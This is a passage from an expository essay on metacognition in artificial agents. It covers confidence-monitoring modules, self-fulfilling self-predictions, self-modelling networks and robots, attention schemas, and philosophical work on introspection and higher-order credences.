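The betting network alone clearly helped only in Asterix. In Space Invaders, the cascade alone did better than the full system. The best evidence for the monitor comes from Seaquest, in which the player has to watch an oxygen supply, avoid enemies and rescue divers. Neither the betting network nor the cascade helped there by itself, but together they more than doubled the score.

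Vargas Mazuera writes that MAPS outperformed the actor-critic agent in every game, but bases this claim on a statistic that measures how consistent an improvement was, not how large. The actor-critic agent's average score was much higher in Breakout and Space Invaders.

In four games with several agents, the betting network alone did not significantly improve performance. MAPS beat the standard agent in two games about harvesting a shared resource and did significantly worse in one about territory. In preliminary runs of a further test, in which agents learned several games in turn, those with a betting network kept an average of 45% of their earlier score after learning one more game, though this varied widely. Performance collapsed after two or more.

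It is also unclear how much of the gain came from monitoring. In the Atari games, the betting network learned to bet high when the latest reward was above a running average, which isn't the same as judging whether an action was right. Training on the bets also adjusted the main network, so the benefit may have come from the extra training signal rather than from the agent using its confidence as it played. The monitor at least needed little extra computation, adding less than 2% to the number of adjustable values and 7% to the training time in the Atari games. The full system took about ten times as long to train as the standard agent, mostly because of the cascade.

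### Do monitors need monitors?

If an agent needs a monitor because its answerer can be wrong, then the monitor, which can also be wrong, seems to need its own monitor, and so on without end.

But a monitor can be useful even if it isn't reliable enough to go unchecked. In the example with two independent readings, the second reading reduces the agent's undetected errors from 16% of its choices to 7%, even though nothing checks that reading. Whether to add a third depends on how many more errors it would catch and what resources it would require, and at some point a designer will reasonably stop adding readings.

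A more practical worry is that a monitor might get stuck in its own work, for example by generating new anomalies while trying to fix old ones. Anderson and Perlis address this by counting too long a delay without progress on a goal as an anomaly. The system must then drop the goal, postpone it or ask for help. The monitor can therefore interrupt itself without a second monitor to watch it.

A separate monitor still leaves some process unmonitored, as Brcic and Yampolskiy's argument about finite sets of processes implies. In Anderson and Perlis's design, the oversight module is the one part that doesn't learn. If its basic way of assessing anomalies is poor, nothing in the system will improve it.

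### Changing one's mind without a second part

A single pathway can also detect errors if evidence keeps arriving after the choice. Suppose an agent chooses +1 on a reading of 0.3, then receives a new reading of −1.5, with the same noise as before, and adds the two. The total is −1.2, and the probability that the choice was right falls to about 8%. Fleming and Daw call this a post-decisional model. The agent uses the same running total to make the choice and later to judge its confidence, without a separate pathway for confidence.

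This is a good objection to the conclusion that an agent needs two components. It doesn't undermine the argument's four steps, which require a partly independent signal. The new reading is such a signal, though it comes from a later time instead of a different place.

Experiments haven't settled which arrangement people use. According to Fleming and Daw, people detect some errors so fast that a single running total may not explain it. But they also cite a comparison by Maniscalco and Lau in which a model that derives confidence from a noisy copy of the choice evidence fitted people's confidence ratings better than models with parallel streams did.

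Another test is whether making a choice affects confidence. If confidence comes from a perfect running total, it shouldn't, because the total already includes the evidence that determined the choice. Fleming and Daw's two-reading model predicts an effect, because the choice provides information about a reading that is no longer available. They cite an experiment in which people judged whether a word was the solution to an anagram. Those who rated their confidence after deciding distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones better than those who rated it before. *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* (2020) reports two more experiments in which people judged their accuracy better when they had information about their own action. The model also predicts lower overall confidence after a choice, but this appeared in only one of those two experiments.

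These results count against a single-pathway model that keeps a perfect running total, but not against every single-pathway model. An agent may remember its choice after forgetting the early evidence behind it, and the choice then becomes informative again.

### One network for both jobs

*A recurrent neural network framework for flexible and adaptive decision making* (2020) describes a single network trained to judge which way a cloud of dots was moving. On half the trials, it could instead take a smaller but certain reward. Although it was given no monitor, the network chose this reward more often when the motion was weak or brief, much as monkeys do in the same task.

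This shows that one network can both decide and act on its uncertainty. But declining a bet requires only low confidence, and one shared reading is enough for that. The objection would be stronger if the network had committed to "left" and then, without new evidence, treated "left" as probably wrong. *Metacognition in human decision-making* (2012) reviews how psychologists have extended models with a single stream of evidence to cover both confidence and error detection, and proposes that people are also sensitive to how reliable the evidence is. Such a model can use more than one quantity even if it has only one pathway.

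A single network could also contain two partly independent signals in different groups of units. It would then meet the argument's requirement without having an identifiable monitor.

### Shared training, shared errors

A separate monitor doesn't guarantee an independent signal. If a developer trains the answerer and the monitor on the same texts, and many of those texts give Sydney as the capital of Australia, both may learn the same mistake. In Fleming and Daw's terms, the noise in the two modules is highly correlated, and at a correlation of 0.9 an agent misses almost nine errors in ten. Two modules may therefore be less useful than one module run twice under different conditions.

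Developers can reduce the overlap. Pasquali and colleagues trained their betting network on random patterns before it encountered the grammar task. Anderson and Perlis's loop relies on expectations about progress, time and rewards, which can fail visibly even when every belief about the task is mistaken. In the example of the capital, a monitor that consulted an atlas would catch the error, but it would be checking the world and not the agent's internal state.

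If the aim is self-knowledge, though, the monitor should not be completely independent of the answerer. A monitor whose readings do not depend on the answerer's state can estimate whether an answer is right, but it cannot report how confident the answerer was. One monitor may struggle to do both jobs well, because depending closely on the answerer's state helps it report that state but makes errors in it harder to detect.

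Theorists disagree about how coupling affects people's ability to tell their right answers from their wrong ones. In Fleming and Daw's model, closer coupling makes people worse at this. They contrast it with a model of memory by Jang, Wallsten and Huber, in which people draw one sample of evidence to retrieve a memory and another to rate their confidence. In that model, closer coupling makes people better at telling right answers from wrong ones, because their confidence then follows what happened during retrieval. The models differ in how they turn evidence into confidence, and Fleming and Daw suggest that experiments could decide between them.

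### A function or a module?

The argument from error detection establishes that an agent needs a distinct *function*. Deciding which way the dots are moving and estimating whether that decision was right are different calculations, and the second requires information beyond what the first used. A distinct *module* is a part that performs this function and that someone could remove, replace or retrain without changing the rest. Fleming and Daw's model requires only the function. They say the two readings might come from parallel pathways or from the same pathway at different times, or one might be a noisy copy of the other.

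Anderson and Perlis's general plan has a separate oversight module, but in the logic they use to build it, the system detects and repairs contradictions in the same reasoning process that produced them. The rule that finds contradictions is one inference rule among others. They contrast this with older systems that handed contradictions to a separate process.

Some evidence suggests that human brains have separable machinery for monitoring their own decisions. Fleming and Daw cite patients with damage to the front of the prefrontal cortex who performed a visual task as well as other people, but whose confidence matched their accuracy less well. When researchers temporarily inactivated part of the thalamus in monkeys, the animals declined more bets but decided as accurately as before. Findings like these show that confidence can fail separately from performance. One region may still not do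 all the monitoring, and the findings are little evidence of how an engineer has to build an artificial agent.

The main reason to give an artificial agent a separate monitoring module is that developers can test it, by switching it off to see which reports stop or by giving it false inputs to see whether the reports change to match. If monitoring is spread through a network, somebody has to find it first, as Kumaran and colleagues did with Gemma's stored assessment of confidence.

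## When the monitor changes what it monitors

An agent needs a monitor mainly so that it can act on the monitor's reports, but acting on a report can make it untrue. Suppose the monitor gives the answer "Sydney" a 40% chance of being right, so the agent looks in an atlas and changes its answer to "Canberra". The 40% may have been a fair estimate for the first answer, but it is far too low for the answer the user gets. If the agent had ignored the report, the estimate would have stayed accurate, but it would not have helped the agent correct its answer.

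In this example the agent can still say truthfully that it *was* 40% confident. The problem is harder when an agent predicts its own next action, because the prediction then helps cause the action.

### Predictions that must allow for themselves

Suppose an agent predicts with probability *q* that it will finish a task, and its later behaviour depends on *q*. Let *f*(*q*) be its actual chance of finishing once it has made that prediction. The prediction is accurate when

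$$q = f(q)$$

Mathematicians call such a number a *fixed point* of *f*, because putting it into *f* gives the same number back.

An agent might work longer on tasks it expects to finish, so that *f*(*q*) = 0.3 + 0.6*q*. If it predicts 50%, it finishes 60% of the time, and if it predicts 90%, it finishes 84% of the time. The only accurate prediction is 75%:

$$q = 0.3 + 0.6q \;\Rightarrow\; 0.4q = 0.3 \;\Rightarrow\; q = 0.75$$

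Another agent might get careless when it is confident, so that *f*(*q*) = 0.9 − 0.8*q*. It finishes only 18% of the time after predicting 90%, but 74% of the time after predicting 20%. Its only accurate prediction is 50%:

$$q = 0.9 - 0.8q \;\Rightarrow\; 1.8q = 0.9 \;\Rightarrow\; q = 0.5$$

Suppose an agent asks for help exactly when *q* is below one half, always succeeds with help and always fails without it. Any prediction below one half leads to certain success, so it should have been 1, and any other prediction leads to certain failure, so it should have been 0. No prediction is accurate, and the best one, exactly one half, is still wrong by 50 percentage points. This is the probabilistic version of the recording bit whose value reverses the fact it records.

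The third agent differs from the others because its chance of success jumps. If *f* is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps, an accurate prediction always exists. The gap *f*(*q*) − *q* can't be negative at *q* = 0, since no probability is below 0, and it can't be positive at *q* = 1, since no probability is above 1. Because the gap is continuous, it must equal zero for some *q* from 0 to 1, and that *q* is an accurate prediction. Herbert Simon used this kind of argument in 1954 to show that a pollster could publish a correct election forecast even if voters reacted to it.

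A designer could therefore repair the third agent by removing the jump. Suppose its chance of asking for help falls steadily from 1 to 0 as *q* rises from 0.4 to 0.6. At *q* = 0.5 it asks half the time and succeeds half the time, so the prediction is accurate. (Logical inductors, an idealised kind of learner, handle self-defeating claims by keeping their probabilities very close to the threshold.)

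Even when an accurate prediction exists, an agent may fail to find it. If the careless agent starts at 80% and always predicts its most recent success rate, its predictions go 80%, 26%, 69%, 35%, approaching 50% from alternate sides. The repaired agent does worse with this method. If it starts by predicting 52%, it succeeds 40% of the time, so it predicts 40% and then succeeds every time. It then predicts 100% and fails every time, and from then on its predictions alternate between 0% and 100%. If it instead moves its prediction only a tenth of the way towards the latest success rate, it goes from 52% to 50.8% to 50.3% and settles near 50%.

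There can also be several accurate predictions. If *f*(*q*) = 3*q*² − 2*q*³, then 0, ½ and 1 are all fixed points. An agent with this *f* that starts by predicting 40% and keeps adopting its latest success rate as its prediction will drift down to 0, where it always fails and correctly predicts that it will. Training an agent only to predict itself well could therefore make it worse at its job. Rewarding only success, however, would teach the careless agent to underrate itself, because it succeeds 90% of the time when it predicts certain failure and only 50% of the time when it predicts accurately.

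### Predicting a choice while making it

Some philosophers think an agent can't assign a probability to a choice it is still making. Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that a theory of rational decision should contain no probabilities for the acts the agent is choosing between. Isaac Levi defended a similar view, that "deliberation crowds out prediction". On this view, an agent deciding whether to accept a task can assign probabilities to how the task would go, but not to whether it will accept.

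One of their arguments is that the odds at which an agent would bet, which normally reveal its credence, don't do so when the bet is on its own choice. Suppose someone offers the agent a bet that costs four dollars and pays ten if it declines the task. The agent can make sure of winning by declining, so whether it buys the bet depends on how much it wants the task, not on how likely it thought it was to decline. Levi also argued that an agent certain of its own rationality would have nothing left to decide. Once it had worked out that accepting was best, it would be certain not to decline, and declining would no longer be an option it could consider.

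The betting argument shows that bets are a bad way to measure this kind of credence, but the credence might exist anyway. James Joyce made this reply in 2002, and Wlodek Rabinowicz concluded the same year that deliberation need not exclude self-prediction. Levi's other argument applies only if the agent is certain what it will do, because an agent that gives itself a 1% chance of declining can still treat declining as an option. Alan Hájek rejected the whole thesis in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016).

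Doing without such credences also has a cost. Suppose the agent wants to know whether its computer will be busy tonight, which depends on whether it accepts the task. By the ordinary rules of probability,

$$P(\text{busy}) = P(\text{busy} \mid \text{accept})\,P(\text{accept}) + P(\text{busy} \mid \text{decline})\,P(\text{decline})$$

If the agent has no probability for accepting, it generally can't work out one for the computer being busy either.

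Joyce holds that an agent's beliefs about its own decisions are self-fulfilling, which he thinks explains why they seem paradoxical. Brian Skyrms had already modelled deliberation in 1990 as a process that can end at a fixed point. His agent starts with probabilities for its own acts, works out which act looks better given them, raises that act's probability, and repeats until the probabilities stop changing. Spohn or Levi could object that the final probability is a decision, not a prediction. That seems partly right, but it can still be an accurate statement of what the agent will do.

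In an agent with two parts, the reporter can predict the answerer's choice much as an outsider would, and neither Spohn nor Levi gives a reason why it shouldn't. Their objection applies only if the prediction reaches the answerer before it has chosen. A designer can prevent this by withholding the prediction until the answerer has chosen, but then the answerer can't use it to make that choice.

### Approximate self-models

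Planning is circular in a similar way. To evaluate a plan, an agent has to predict what it will do later, which depends on how it will evaluate plans then. To predict this exactly, the agent would have to simulate itself, including the simulation it is running.

Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015) proposes a self-modelling framework for agents with limited computing power. It is intended partly to let an agent evaluate an increase in its own resources, which requires some idea of what it would do with them. Hibbard avoids the circularity of self-modelling by having agents learn only approximate models of themselves, which needn't contain a further copy of the model.

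This removes the endless series of simulations but doesn't guarantee an accurate prediction. If the careless agent learns a rough model from its own record and then acts on it, its behaviour changes and the record is out of date. The agent still has to find 50%, and the example of the repaired agent shows that learning from recent results can miss that value altogether.

### Networks that make themselves predictable

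A network can improve its self-predictions by changing the prediction or by changing itself. Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, tested what happens when training allows both. They trained networks to classify handwritten digits, small colour photographs and film reviews. Some of the networks also had to predict the activations of one or more of their own layers. Training minimised the sum of two errors:

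$$L = w_c L_c + \frac{w_s}{n}\,(\hat a - a)^2$$

Here *L*c is the error on the main task, *a* is the list of *n* activations, *â* is the network's prediction of them, and the two weights set the importance of each task. Both *a* and *â* depend on the network's parameters, so training can reduce the difference between them by changing either the predictions or the activations themselves.

After training, the researchers removed the self-predicting outputs and measured the complexity of the remaining network in two ways. They used the spread of the weights in the final layer, since many weights near zero suggest a simpler network, and the real log canonical threshold, which estimates how many adjustable values a network effectively uses.

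Self-prediction lowered both measures on all three tasks. The paper gives the sizes of these reductions only in graphs. Most of the results depend on how heavily training weighted self-prediction. On digits, the threshold fell further with each increase in that weighting, except in some small networks. On photographs, the threshold also fell steadily, but the spread of the network's weights did not fall steadily. On film reviews, both measures fell steadily. Accuracy mostly stayed the same or dropped slightly, but it improved slightly on film reviews. The heaviest weightings stopped the smallest digit networks from learning the main task properly.

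Whether these networks learned anything about themselves is less clear. A comment on the researchers' own post, *Self-prediction acts as an emergent regularizer*, points out that a network could always guess that its activations are zero and then shrink them until the guess was nearly right. The algebra in the researchers' reply shows why this is possible. If the output layer predicts the activations by multiplying them by a table of weights *W*, and we ignore a constant term, the error is

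$$\|Wa - a\|^2 = \|(W - I)\,a\|^2$$

where *I* is the table that copies its input unchanged. The error gets smaller if *W* becomes more like a copier, or if there is less activity to copy. The researchers reply that the pressure on the weights depends on how the activations vary together and doesn't simply push them towards zero. They also report that *W* moves towards copying without reaching it. They agreed that comparing self-prediction with a direct penalty on large activations would be a good test, and said they planned to run it.

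A network can become simpler without gaining self-knowledge, since developers can simplify it by penalising large weights without giving it any representation of itself. If a network's activations are near zero and it always guesses zero, its guess is accurate but not grounded. A network that copies its activations does meet the grounding condition, but copying numbers it already has shows little more self-knowledge than a battery gauge has. The experiment does show that training a system to know itself can change the system, and that we can't tell from a falling prediction error alone how much of the improvement came from that change.

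### Robots that test their own bodies

A robot's leg doesn't get longer because the robot believes it is long, so a model of a body mostly avoids this circularity. The robot can also use its movements as experiments. In 2006, Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson built a four-legged robot that had to work out how its own parts fitted together. It worked in a loop:

1. It made a movement and recorded what its sensors registered.
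2. It generated several models of its body that could explain the readings.
3. It looked for a movement about which the models made different predictions, and tried that one next.

After several rounds, the robot used its best model to plan a way of walking. When the researchers removed part of a leg, it revised its model and found another gait. Tomaszewski (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, cites the robot as a precedent for artificial agents that learn useful models of themselves. Yuhang Hu, Jiong Lin and Hod Lipson described a more recent version in *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (2025). Their robots learned to predict their own shape and movement from short videos of themselves, and used what they learned to plan movements, detect damage and recover from it.

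Tomaszewski applied the same approach to the inside of a network. The network disabled or replaced its own components, recorded how its performance changed, and trained a self-model to predict the effects of changes it had not tried. The main test used an artificial network with 24 components whose roles were known to the experimenter but not to the learner. Increasing the number of tests on pairs of components from 4 to 56 cut the average prediction error from 0.0335 to 0.0148. Shuffling the results among the changes raised the error from 0.0138 to 0.0740, which shows that the self-model depended on what each change actually did.

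The self-model was good at detecting components that could replace each other, but unreliable at detecting components that only worked well together. Choosing repairs with it worked better than choosing at random, but not significantly better than consulting a plain record of past results. Choosing which experiments to run was also difficult. The 2006 robot looked for movements that would distinguish between its models, but Tomaszewski's rule for choosing informative tests led to no faster learning than random selection, and often did worse when there were few tests.

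### A useful model can be a rough one

The neuroscientist Michael Graziano proposes that the brain controls its attention using a simplified model of that attention, called an *attention schema*. Attention here means selecting some signals for deeper processing. The schema resembles the body schema, the brain's model of the body, which helps control movement without representing every muscle fibre.

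According to *The attention schema theory*, this model leaves out most of the mechanism of attention and depicts awareness as a "mysterious, physically impossible property". People say they are aware because their brains report what the model contains. Graziano (2024), in *Illusionism Big and Small*, compares such a model to a photograph of a house that has been photocopied too many times. The house is real, but it isn't three inches tall with smudged edges. He prefers "caricature" to "illusion" because a caricature has a real subject and can serve a purpose. He also notes that people can't introspect the pattern of blood flow in their brains because, as far as anyone knows, the brain doesn't represent it in a form they can use. If he is right, an agent can report a state from within only if it has some internal representation of that state, though the representation can be badly distorted.

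Experiments with neural networks have tested whether such a model helps with control. *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent* (Wilterson and Graziano, 2021) introduced a task in which an agent has to follow a falling ball across a noisy grid and catch it with a paddle. The agent can move a window of attention, and the grid is free of noise inside the window. The researchers gave the agent a built-in copy of the window's position, and it learned the task less well without this copy.

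Piefke, Doerig and colleagues (2024) asked in *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema* whether an agent could learn its own schema and whether the schema had to be exact. They replaced the built-in copy with a black square on a separate grid, which the agent could move freely. The table gives average rewards when half the pixels outside the window were noise.

| Agent | Following the ball (maximum 4) | Catching the ball (maximum 2) |
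|---|---|---|
| Free to move the square | 3.74 | 1.73 |
| Built-in copy of the window's position | 3.73 | 1.77 |
| Free to move the square, but with its moves then randomised | 0.93 | −0.03 |
| Trained without the square | −0.39 | −0.84 |

The agent learned to use the square to keep track of its attention, but the square did not follow the window exactly. A separate network correctly identified the window's position 61% of the time from the square alone, 60% from the noisy picture alone, and 81% from both, so the square added information to what the agent could already see. The square mattered most at intermediate levels of noise. When every pixel outside the window was black, the window was easy to see, and randomising the square did little harm.

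This is good evidence that a self-model can guide an agent well without being a copy of what it describes. It is weaker evidence for Graziano's claim that the brain's model contains something false. The square left out information, but nothing in the experiment suggests that it misled the agent about its attention.

An attention schema may also make an agent easier for others to understand. Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024), in *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained networks to tell another network's real attention patterns from scrambled ones. Accuracy was 53%, close to guessing, when neither network had a schema, 55% when only the judging network had one, 71% when only the observed network had one, and 81% when both did. Schemas made no significant difference to how well the networks classified pictures. In a cooperative colouring game,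 where pairs lost points for choosing the same pixels, two networks with schemas averaged 2.04 points, compared with 1.76 for two without. Liu, Bolotta and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Schema in Neural Agents*, also got their best results in cooperative tasks from agents that used a schema for internal control, though they call these results preliminary.

Farrell and colleagues suggest that learning to predict itself makes a network more regular, as Premakumar and colleagues found, but Farrell and colleagues' design allows another explanation. Their networks with schemas also had a mechanism that switched off some of the attention before the patterns were passed on. Those patterns might be easier to tell from scrambled ones because they were sparser, whether or not the network had learned to predict them. A fairer comparison would keep this mechanism and remove only the training in self-prediction.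 If the effect is real, it may not suit every designer, since Hibbard lists avoiding prediction by other agents among the benefits of his self-modelling framework.

A self-model can also start out false and become true because the agent uses it. In *Software Agents with Concerns of Their Own*, Botelho, Nunes and colleagues (2015) describe a program with no initial notion of goals that observes its own actions and infers what goals would explain them. They accept that the program may only have been following rules, and that the goals may be just an interpretation of its behaviour. But they also demonstrate a design in which the program can change its behaviour after it comes to see itself as pursuing goals. If it adopts the goals it inferred, "I am trying to stack these blocks" becomes an accurate description, even if it was false when the program first inferred it.

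## Beliefs about one's own probabilities

An agent that is 80% confident that Canberra is Australia's capital may be certain that it is 80% confident, or it may think its confidence could be 70% or 90%. Logicians first studied a simpler version of this question by asking whether an agent that knows something always knows that it knows it.

### Knowing that one knows

Let *Kp* mean that the agent knows that *p*. An agent with perfect insight into its own knowledge meets two conditions:

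$$Kp \rightarrow KKp \qquad\qquad \neg Kp \rightarrow K\neg Kp$$

*Positive introspection*, or the KK principle, means that if an agent knows something, it knows that it knows it. *Negative introspection* means that if an agent doesn't know something, it knows that it doesn't.

If we replace knowledge with belief, a program can meet both conditions by keeping its beliefs in a list and searching it. If it finds "Canberra is the capital", it concludes that it believes this, and if the search fails, it concludes that it doesn't. The second conclusion is harder to reach if the program also counts everything that follows from the list as a belief, because in a rich enough logic no procedure can always establish that something doesn't follow.

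Knowledge is more demanding than belief because it has to be true. Suppose the list says that Sydney is the capital of Australia. The program doesn't know this, but when it finds the entry it will conclude that it does, so negative introspection fails. Negative introspection can also fail without any false belief. *On the Consistency among Prior, Posteriors, and Information Sets* (Fukuda, 2019) connects such failures with unawareness, where an agent doesn't know something and also doesn't know that it doesn't know it.

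In *Belief change with noisy sensing in the situation calculus*, Ma, Liu and Miller (2012) designed an agent with unreliable sensors that still meets both conditions for belief. The agent ranks a set of possible situations by plausibility and believes whatever is true in all the top-ranked ones. In an earlier design, a sensor reading eliminated every situation that conflicted with it. If a faulty sensor reported that a light was on when it was off, the agent could discard the true situation and later find that no possible situation was left. Ma and colleagues' agent only changes the ranking. Its beliefs about what it believes are always correct, even when its belief about the light is false.

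### A margin for error

The philosopher Timothy Williamson made an influential attack on positive introspection in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000). His argument applies to any agent that can't tell very similar situations apart. He later used the example of a clock with no markings and a single hand that jumps from minute to minute. Suppose the hand is at minute 20 and the agent can tell its position only to within one minute, so it can rule out 22 but not 21. The argument has five premises:

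1. If the hand is at a given minute, the agent doesn't know that it isn't at the next one. This is the *margin for error*.
2. The agent knows the first premise, perhaps because it has tested its own eyesight.
3. The agent knows whatever follows from what it knows.
4. If the agent knows something, it knows that it knows it.
5. The agent knows that the hand isn't at 22.

By the fourth and fifth premises, the agent knows that it knows the hand isn't at 22. It also knows that if the hand were at 21, it wouldn't know this. It can therefore infer, and so come to know, that the hand isn't at 21. By the same reasoning, starting from 21, it comes to know that the hand isn't at 20. This is impossible, because the hand is at 20 and nobody can know something false.

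Williamson rejects the fourth premise. He thinks the agent knows that the hand isn't at 22 but doesn't know that it knows this, because for all it knows the hand is at 21, in which case it wouldn't know that the hand isn't at 22. Rejecting the third premise instead is less attractive because the argument needs only two short inferences, although real agents miss many consequences of what they know.

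A defender of positive introspection can reject the first premise. Suppose the agent sees the clock through a camera that stores a reading, and knows that the reading is never off by more than a minute. If the reading is 20, the agent knows that the hand is at 19, 20 or 21. It knows this even if the hand is at 21, so it then knows that the hand isn't at the next minute, 22, and the first premise is false. It also knows that it knows this, since it can check the stored reading.

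This reply works better for digital machines than for people. Williamson could answer that people can't perfectly distinguish one visual appearance from a slightly different one, so their knowledge of appearances needs a margin for error too. A digital machine can distinguish stored numbers exactly, though it still has to know the camera's maximum error.

### Certain, but probably not certain

The clock becomes stranger when the agent has credences. Suppose it divides its credence equally among the three positions it can't rule out, and let *H* be the claim that the hand is at 19, 20 or 21. The agent's credence in *H* depends on where the hand is:

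| Position of the hand | Positions the agent can't rule out | Credence in *H* |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 18, 19, 20 | 2/3 |
| 20 | 19, 20, 21 | 1 |
| 21 | 20, 21, 22 | 2/3 |

The hand is at 20, so the agent is certain of *H*. Now suppose that it knows this table but can't read its own credences directly. It would be certain of *H* only if the hand were exactly at 20, and it gives that a probability of one third. Its expected credence in *H* is the average of the last column, weighted by the probability of each position:

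$$\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac23+\tfrac13\cdot 1+\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac23=\tfrac29+\tfrac39+\tfrac29=\tfrac79$$

So the agent is certain of *H* while thinking that it probably isn't certain of *H*.

The sharp cut-off at one minute isn't essential. In Christensen (2010), *Rational Reflection*, a viewer, Chloe, gives 30% to the hand being at 21, 20% each to 20 and 22, and 10% each to 19 and 23. If her credences would follow the same pattern centred on the hand's position wherever it was, her expected credence in 21 is about 0.3² + 2 × 0.2² + 2 × 0.1² = 19%, well below her actual 30%.

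Christensen and Elga (2013), in *The puzzle of the unmarked clock and the new rational reflection principle*, mainly ask what credences a viewer *should* have. In their versions, the viewer thinks that her confidence is probably too high and definitely not too low, which is usually a reason to lower it. Elga's example is Pangloss, who is 99% confident that peace talks will succeed but believes that he is often overconfident about good outcomes and never underconfident. Pangloss should become less confident, but according to Elga the clock viewer shouldn't, because if the right credence in *H* is only two thirds, the hand is at 19 or 21, where *H* is still true.

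Dorst (2018), in *Higher-Order Uncertainty*, distinguishes the credences an agent has from those its evidence supports. An agent could read its own credence perfectly and still doubt whether it was the right one. In the simple clock, however, the two kinds of uncertainty are hard to separate. If the agent always responds correctly to the hand and a monitor shows that its credence in *H* is 1, it can infer from the table that the hand is at 20. The agent would thus learn more about the clock from reading its own credence than from looking at the clock, and its credences would change as a result.

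The clock also leads to odd decisions. Suppose someone offers the agent a ticket for 80 cents that pays a dollar if *H* is true. The agent is certain of *H*, so it expects to gain 20 cents by buying. Suppose it could also leave the decision to an assistant who does whatever the agent's evidence supports. The assistant would buy the ticket only if the hand was at 20, since at 19 or 21 the evidence supports a credence of only two thirds. The agent gives the hand a one-third chance of being at 20, so it expects to gain only about 7 cents by leaving the decision to the assistant.

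Dorst, in *Evidence*, argues that rational credences can't work like this. If using evidence costs nothing, an agent should never expect to do better by ignoring it. He proves that meeting this condition requires a form of positive introspection: if you should be sure of something, you should be sure that you should be sure of it. This is a serious reply to Williamson, although it concerns certainty, not knowledge. Someone who finds the clock realistic could still attribute the 13-cent loss to poor eyesight. McCutcheon (2018), in *Random and Systematic Error in the Puzzle of the Unmarked Clock*, objects instead to how Christensen and Elga use the example, arguing that both overlook that ideal agents make only random errors.

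### Probabilities of probabilities

The agent in the clock example assigns a probability to its own credence being 1. Such probabilities are called *second-order* or *higher-order* probabilities. Kyburg (2013), in *Higher Order Probabilities*, contrasts two cases. You might be almost certain that a coin's chance of heads is 50%. Or you might put the chance that someone in a blue suit will choose a blue tie at 80%, but be no more than 50% confident in that figure.

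According to Kyburg, Brian Skyrms argued that a correct account of belief needs higher-order probabilities. They reflect a difference in people's psychology and help explain how beliefs change, since you would give up the 80% for the tie more readily than the 50% for the coin. Chaim Gaifman also defended higher-order probabilities and gave them a formal semantics that distinguishes them mathematically from ordinary probabilities.

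Kyburg replies that ordinary joint probabilities can always do the same work. Suppose *P*₁, *P*₂ and so on are the first-order probability functions that might be correct, and *PP*(*P*ᵢ) is the second-order probability that *P*ᵢ is the correct one. To choose between acts, an agent calculates the expected utility of each act *A* over all possible worlds *w*:

$$\sum_{i}\sum_{w} PP(P_i)\,P_i(w)\,U(A,w)$$

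The product *PP*(*P*ᵢ)*P*ᵢ(*w*) is the joint probability that *P*ᵢ is correct and *w* is the actual world. Summing these joint probabilities over the worlds gives the second-order probabilities.

For example, suppose coin A is fair, while coin B is equally likely to land heads 90% of the time or 10% of the time. You should give heads a 50% chance on the first toss of either coin. If the first toss lands heads, you should still give coin A a 50% chance of heads on the next toss, but coin B is now probably the kind that favours heads, so its chance rises to

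$$0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.1=82\%$$

An ordinary joint distribution over the coin's bias and its tosses shows this difference, which the single figure of 50% doesn't. Kyburg accepts that separate first- and second-order probabilities might sometimes be easier to compute with, but notes that they can lose information, because different joint distributions can have the same marginal distributions.

Kyburg's argument is convincing for coins, whose biases are facts about the world, but it matters less for self-knowledge. "My credence in heads is 50%" can also be an ordinary claim in a joint distribution, but it is still a claim about the agent, and the agent can be wrong about it. Kyburg also assumes that an agent's credence must equal its expectation of the correct credence. He says that an agent that broke this rule would be committed to betting against itself. The clock agent breaks the rule,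 with a credence of 1 and an expectation of 7/9, so the dispute is over whether the rule should apply to an agent's beliefs about its own credences.

### Assuming that agents know their credences

Many formal models avoid these problems by assuming that agents are certain of their own credences. If such an agent gives a claim a probability of at least 80%, it is certain that it does, and if it gives less, it is certain of that too. Fukuda shows that, under some further conditions, such an agent's outright beliefs must all be true, and it must know what it doesn't know. The result assumes countably many possible states of the world, each with nonzero prior probability. It also assumes that the agent's prior credences equal the average of its possible later ones, and that the agent gives probability 1 to whatever it believes outright.

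The assumption also makes a monitor unnecessary, because an agent that is certain of its credences, and right about them, can't misread them or learn anything by checking them. This poorly describes a language model that states 80% when the probability of its answer is 50%, if the 50% is its credence.

Being certain of the credence one *should* have causes another problem. In *Evidence*, Dorst imagines that you and a colleague look at two spoons, and you are 70% confident that the top one is longer. You then learn that your colleague, who has the same evidence, is less confident. If you were certain that the evidence supported exactly 70%, you would conclude that your colleague had misjudged it and have no reason to change your mind. Dorst thinks you should become less confident, which makes sense only if you were at least a little unsure what the evidence supported.

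Christensen makes a similar point with the example of a pilot who has just calculated that there is enough fuel to reach a more distant airstrip, and then notices that the altimeter reads 10,825 feet. At that altitude, lack of oxygen can impair judgement without the pilot feeling any different. The pilot therefore has a reason to be less confident in the calculation, even though the altitude is not evidence about how much fuel is left. An agent's beliefs about its own reliability should affect its other beliefs, though the clock example shows that the effect shouldn't always be the most obvious one.

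### Deferring to one's own credences

The most obvious way is deference. *Deference Done Right* includes a person's own current credences among the experts they might defer to, alongside objective chances and their own future credences. The usual rule is called *Reflection*:

$$P(q \mid P(q)=t)=t$$

The *P* inside the brackets stands for the agent's credence, whatever it turns out to be. For example, supposing that its credence in rain is 70%, the agent should give rain a probability of 70%.

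The clock agent breaks this rule. If it supposes that its credence in *H* is two thirds, it can infer that the hand is at 19 or 21, so

$$P(H \mid P(H)=\tfrac23)=1$$

Elga proves that the conflict is general, using a version of Reflection that applies to all of an agent's credences at once. In his version the expert is the set of credences that would be ideal for the agent:

1. Suppose the agent thinks that some set of credences *P*′ might be the ideal one.
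2. On the supposition that *P*′ is ideal, the agent must be certain that *P*′ is ideal.
3. Reflection requires the agent to adopt the credences in *P*′ on that supposition.
4. *P*′ must therefore give probability 1 to the claim that *P*′ is ideal.

Reflection thus allows an agent to defer only to credences that are certain of their own correctness. Elga's remedy is to let the expert learn the same fact as the agent:

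$$P(q \mid P'\text{ is ideal})=P'(q \mid P'\text{ is ideal})$$

The clock example satisfies this rule, known as *New Reflection*. If the agent supposes that the credences for position 19 are ideal, it is certain that the hand is at 19. Conditioning those credences on the fact that they are ideal also gives certainty that the hand is at 19.

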